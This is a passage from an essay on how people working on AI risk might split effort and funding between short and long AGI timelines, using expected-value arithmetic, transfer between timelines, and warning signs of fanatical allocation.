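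People also differ in what they can do. Delaney thinks employees of leading AI companies and people in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. Toby Ord gave similar advice in an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026). He wants somebody to prepare for each plausible date, but doesn't think everyone has to prepare for all of them. His example is a town beside a volcano that may erupt within a year or not for a decade. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which would be finished in time only if the eruption came later.

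### Hedging and betting

Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, distinguishes between hedging against early AI and betting on it. To hedge is to put somewhat more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. To bet is to act as though AI will in fact come early. A field that devotes 43% of its effort to a scenario with a 20% probability is hedging heavily, but still leaves more than half its effort for later dates. (Levin's weights lead to a similar figure, 44% for the years before 2029.)

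Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge more. He believes people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly and may have started to bet, though he isn't sure, because it is hard to know what the whole field is working on. One reader disagreed, pointing out that researchers working on problems other than alignment rarely consider how to solve them if AI came soon. Delaney suggests measuring how much of the field's effort goes to each timeline. Without that measurement, people who agree on the ideal split can still disagree about where the next researcher should go.

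Ord uses his own work as an example. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there was no time to write another. A book takes about five years to have an effect, because he has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then allow at least a year for its ideas to spread. But he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so another book would keep about 80% of the value it would have if he were sure of having enough time.

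The multiplier raises the value of the alternatives to the book, but it doesn't change the 80% chance that the book comes out in time. Suppose Ord could instead do direct work worth 1 unit if AI takes more than five years and 3 units if it comes sooner. The expected value of the direct work is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units. The book is the better choice if coming out in time would make it worth more than 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75 units. Without the multiplier, the threshold would be 1.25 units. With the multiplier and a 65% chance of AI arriving within five years, it would be about 6.6 units.

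Ord accepts that neglectedness makes direct work more valuable now, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after considering them, since people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, which hardly matters if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. He also warned that people avoid long projects for fear of feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of their work obsolete, although a decision can be right even if it turns out badly.

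Factors of 10 and 100 need as much scrutiny when they favour long timelines as when they favour short ones. Ord's evidence includes Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate more to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that the project has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have. But Giving What We Can is one of the most successful projects of its kind, and a typical founder should expect much less.

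### What can wait

Delaney argues that starting with short timelines keeps more options open. If AI doesn't arrive early, people who prepared for short timelines can still change their plans, but people who prepared for 2040 may have no time to change theirs if it arrives in 2028. One reader concluded that everyone should do short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later, if there is still time.

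The researcher can put a value on this flexibility. Suppose her ten-year student programme would do V units of good if it finished before AI arrived. She gives AI a 45% chance of arriving within ten years and a 55% chance within thirteen. If she starts the programme today, its expected value is 0.55V. If she first spends three years on short-timeline work, the programme's expected value falls to 0.45V. She should therefore do the short-timeline work first if that work is worth more than 0.1V. If doing the short-timeline work meant giving up the programme forever, that work would have to be worth more than 0.55V.

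Delaney makes an exception for work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a movement, because nobody can squeeze it into the last few years. If a programme grows by 10–25% a year, as the effective altruism movement has historically, starting three years late will make it 25–49% smaller at any later date. Delaying the student programme would then lose between about 0.21V and 0.32V, instead of 0.1V.

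The field can also leave some work until later, because people who join in the 2030s will be able to help if AI takes that long. Suppose 2,000 people work on AI safety today, another 2,000 will join too late to help on a short timeline, and returns are logarithmic. If short timelines have a 20% probability and no multiplier, they should get 20% of the combined effort of all 4,000 people, which is 800 people, or 40% of today's field. If 8,000 people were going to join later instead of 2,000, by the same reasoning everyone working today would work on short timelines, and the later recruits would do all the work on long ones.

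Outsiders might mistake that second allocation for a bet on early AI. It is reasonable if the recruits will come and won't need groundwork laid today, but somebody has to run the programmes that recruit them. The calculation already accounts for the shortage of people working on short timelines, so adding a multiplier for neglectedness would count that shortage twice.

### How well work transfers between timelines

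So far, most of these calculations have treated work for one timeline as useless on the other, although some advocates expect short-timeline work to transfer better than long-timeline work. Let k be the good that short-timeline work does on a long timeline, as a fraction of what work designed for that timeline would do, and let j be the equivalent fraction for long-timeline work on a short timeline. With a probability of 20% and a multiplier of 3, the expected values are

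short-timeline work: 0.6 + 0.8k

long-timeline work: 0.8 + 0.6j

If work aimed at one timeline is useless on the other, long-timeline work is better, at 0.8 against 0.6. But suppose short-timeline work is half as useful as long-timeline work when timelines turn out to be long (k = 0.5), and long-timeline work is a tenth as useful as short-timeline work when they turn out to be short (j = 0.1). Short-timeline work is then better, at 1.0 against 0.86. A difference in transfer can therefore make short-timeline work the better choice even when the short timeline has less than half the total weight.

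One reason to expect k to be fairly high, according to Forethought, is that direct work aimed at short timelines builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. But k can also be negative. Ord worries that people may compromise their principles to please the politicians and companies that are powerful now, or issue warnings that discredit them if AI doesn't come soon. If k is −0.25, short-timeline work is worth only 0.4.

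The value of j is also disputed. According to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, theoretical research that would take humans decades can still help on a short timeline, because future AI researchers could take it over. Even an incomplete theory would help people tell those systems what to work on, which would make people less dependent on the systems' judgement. One commenter thought that short timelines would still make such research about ten times less useful, and that the time might be better spent on the safety of current AI systems or on policy. Another pointed out that AI companies will control much of the computing power, so an agenda their leaders don't respect may never get any. Researchers who hope to hand their work over to AI therefore have a reason to make it clear and credible, even if that takes time.

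### Advice for different resources

Forethought's advice depends on what someone has to offer. Researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines if they want to prevent an AI takeover. Skilled people are likely to be scarcer than money on such timelines, and Forethought finds it plausible that these people could reduce risk enough more on short timelines than on a 2035 timeline to outweigh the latter's more valuable future.

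Funders trying to prevent a takeover should focus on timelines closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, because new organisations have little time to grow or train staff. Longer timelines also make it more likely that funders will have a period when they can pay for many human-level AI researchers that people can still control. Funders could spend far more on these than on hiring humans, because once one AI worker can do a job, they can pay for as many copies as they need.

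Forethought tentatively recommends that people who want to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover focus on timelines around 2045, because a takeover is then less likely to make their work useless. Forethought isn't sure whether they could also have a larger effect on the future if timelines are long. They would understand the problems better, but might have less influence over the leading AI projects, particularly if governments or Chinese companies ran them.

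*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, an older modelling paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, instead concludes that the community should probably spend faster. It also finds that strategies that do well across many possible worlds involve faster spending. Its model represents other people's research poorly, which matters most on long timelines. The two recommendations are partly compatible, since a funder can spend money this year on an organisation that will do its best work in 2035.

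Forethought's advice covers only leverage, so each person still has to multiply it by the probability of each timeline. A funder who gave 2027 a 50% chance and 2035 a 20% chance should focus on 2035 only if her money would do more than 2.5 times as much good in the 2035 timeline as in the 2027 one.

### Signs that an allocation has become fanatical

It is a warning sign if a budget stays entirely on short timelines after its owner halves the multiplier. If short timelines have a probability of 20% and returns are logarithmic, halving a multiplier of 3 lowers their share of the budget from 43% to 27%. With a probability of 15% and the stacked multiplier of 243, halving lowers the share only from 98% to 96%, and it takes six halvings to bring it below half. Like the cap test, this shows how much the plan depends on the size of the multiplier.

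A plan can stay the same after the halving without being Pascalian. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly arrive within three years doesn't need a multiplier to justify her plan, and if she is wrong, the mistake is in her forecast. A choice between two options can also stay the same because one is clearly better, as in Levin's example of the policy job and the master's degree.

Another sign is that the plan leaves out any harm it would do if AI takes longer. Suppose an organisation announces that AI will transform the world by 2028. The announcement does 3 units of good if it is right and 1 unit of harm if it is wrong, because officials stop listening to the organisation. With a 20% chance of being right, the announcement has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. An organisation that left out the harm would count it as a gain of 0.6. Individuals can make the same mistake by ignoring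 the savings and qualifications they would need if they were still working in 2040.

A third sign is that an advocate finds a new reason to raise her multiplier every time the probability of a short timeline falls, much as Pascal's mugger raises his offer. If the probability falls from 20% to 10%, a multiplier of 3 gives the short timeline 25% of the weight instead of 43%. Keeping the share at 43% would take a multiplier of 6.75. She may have a good reason to raise the multiplier, such as evidence that fewer people are preparing for early AI than she thought. She can guard against raising it just to preserve the share by writing down her multiplier and her reasons for it before she looks at the next forecast. The same multiplier should also move effort towards short timelines when their probability rises. At 50%, a multiplier of 3 gives them 75% of the weight.
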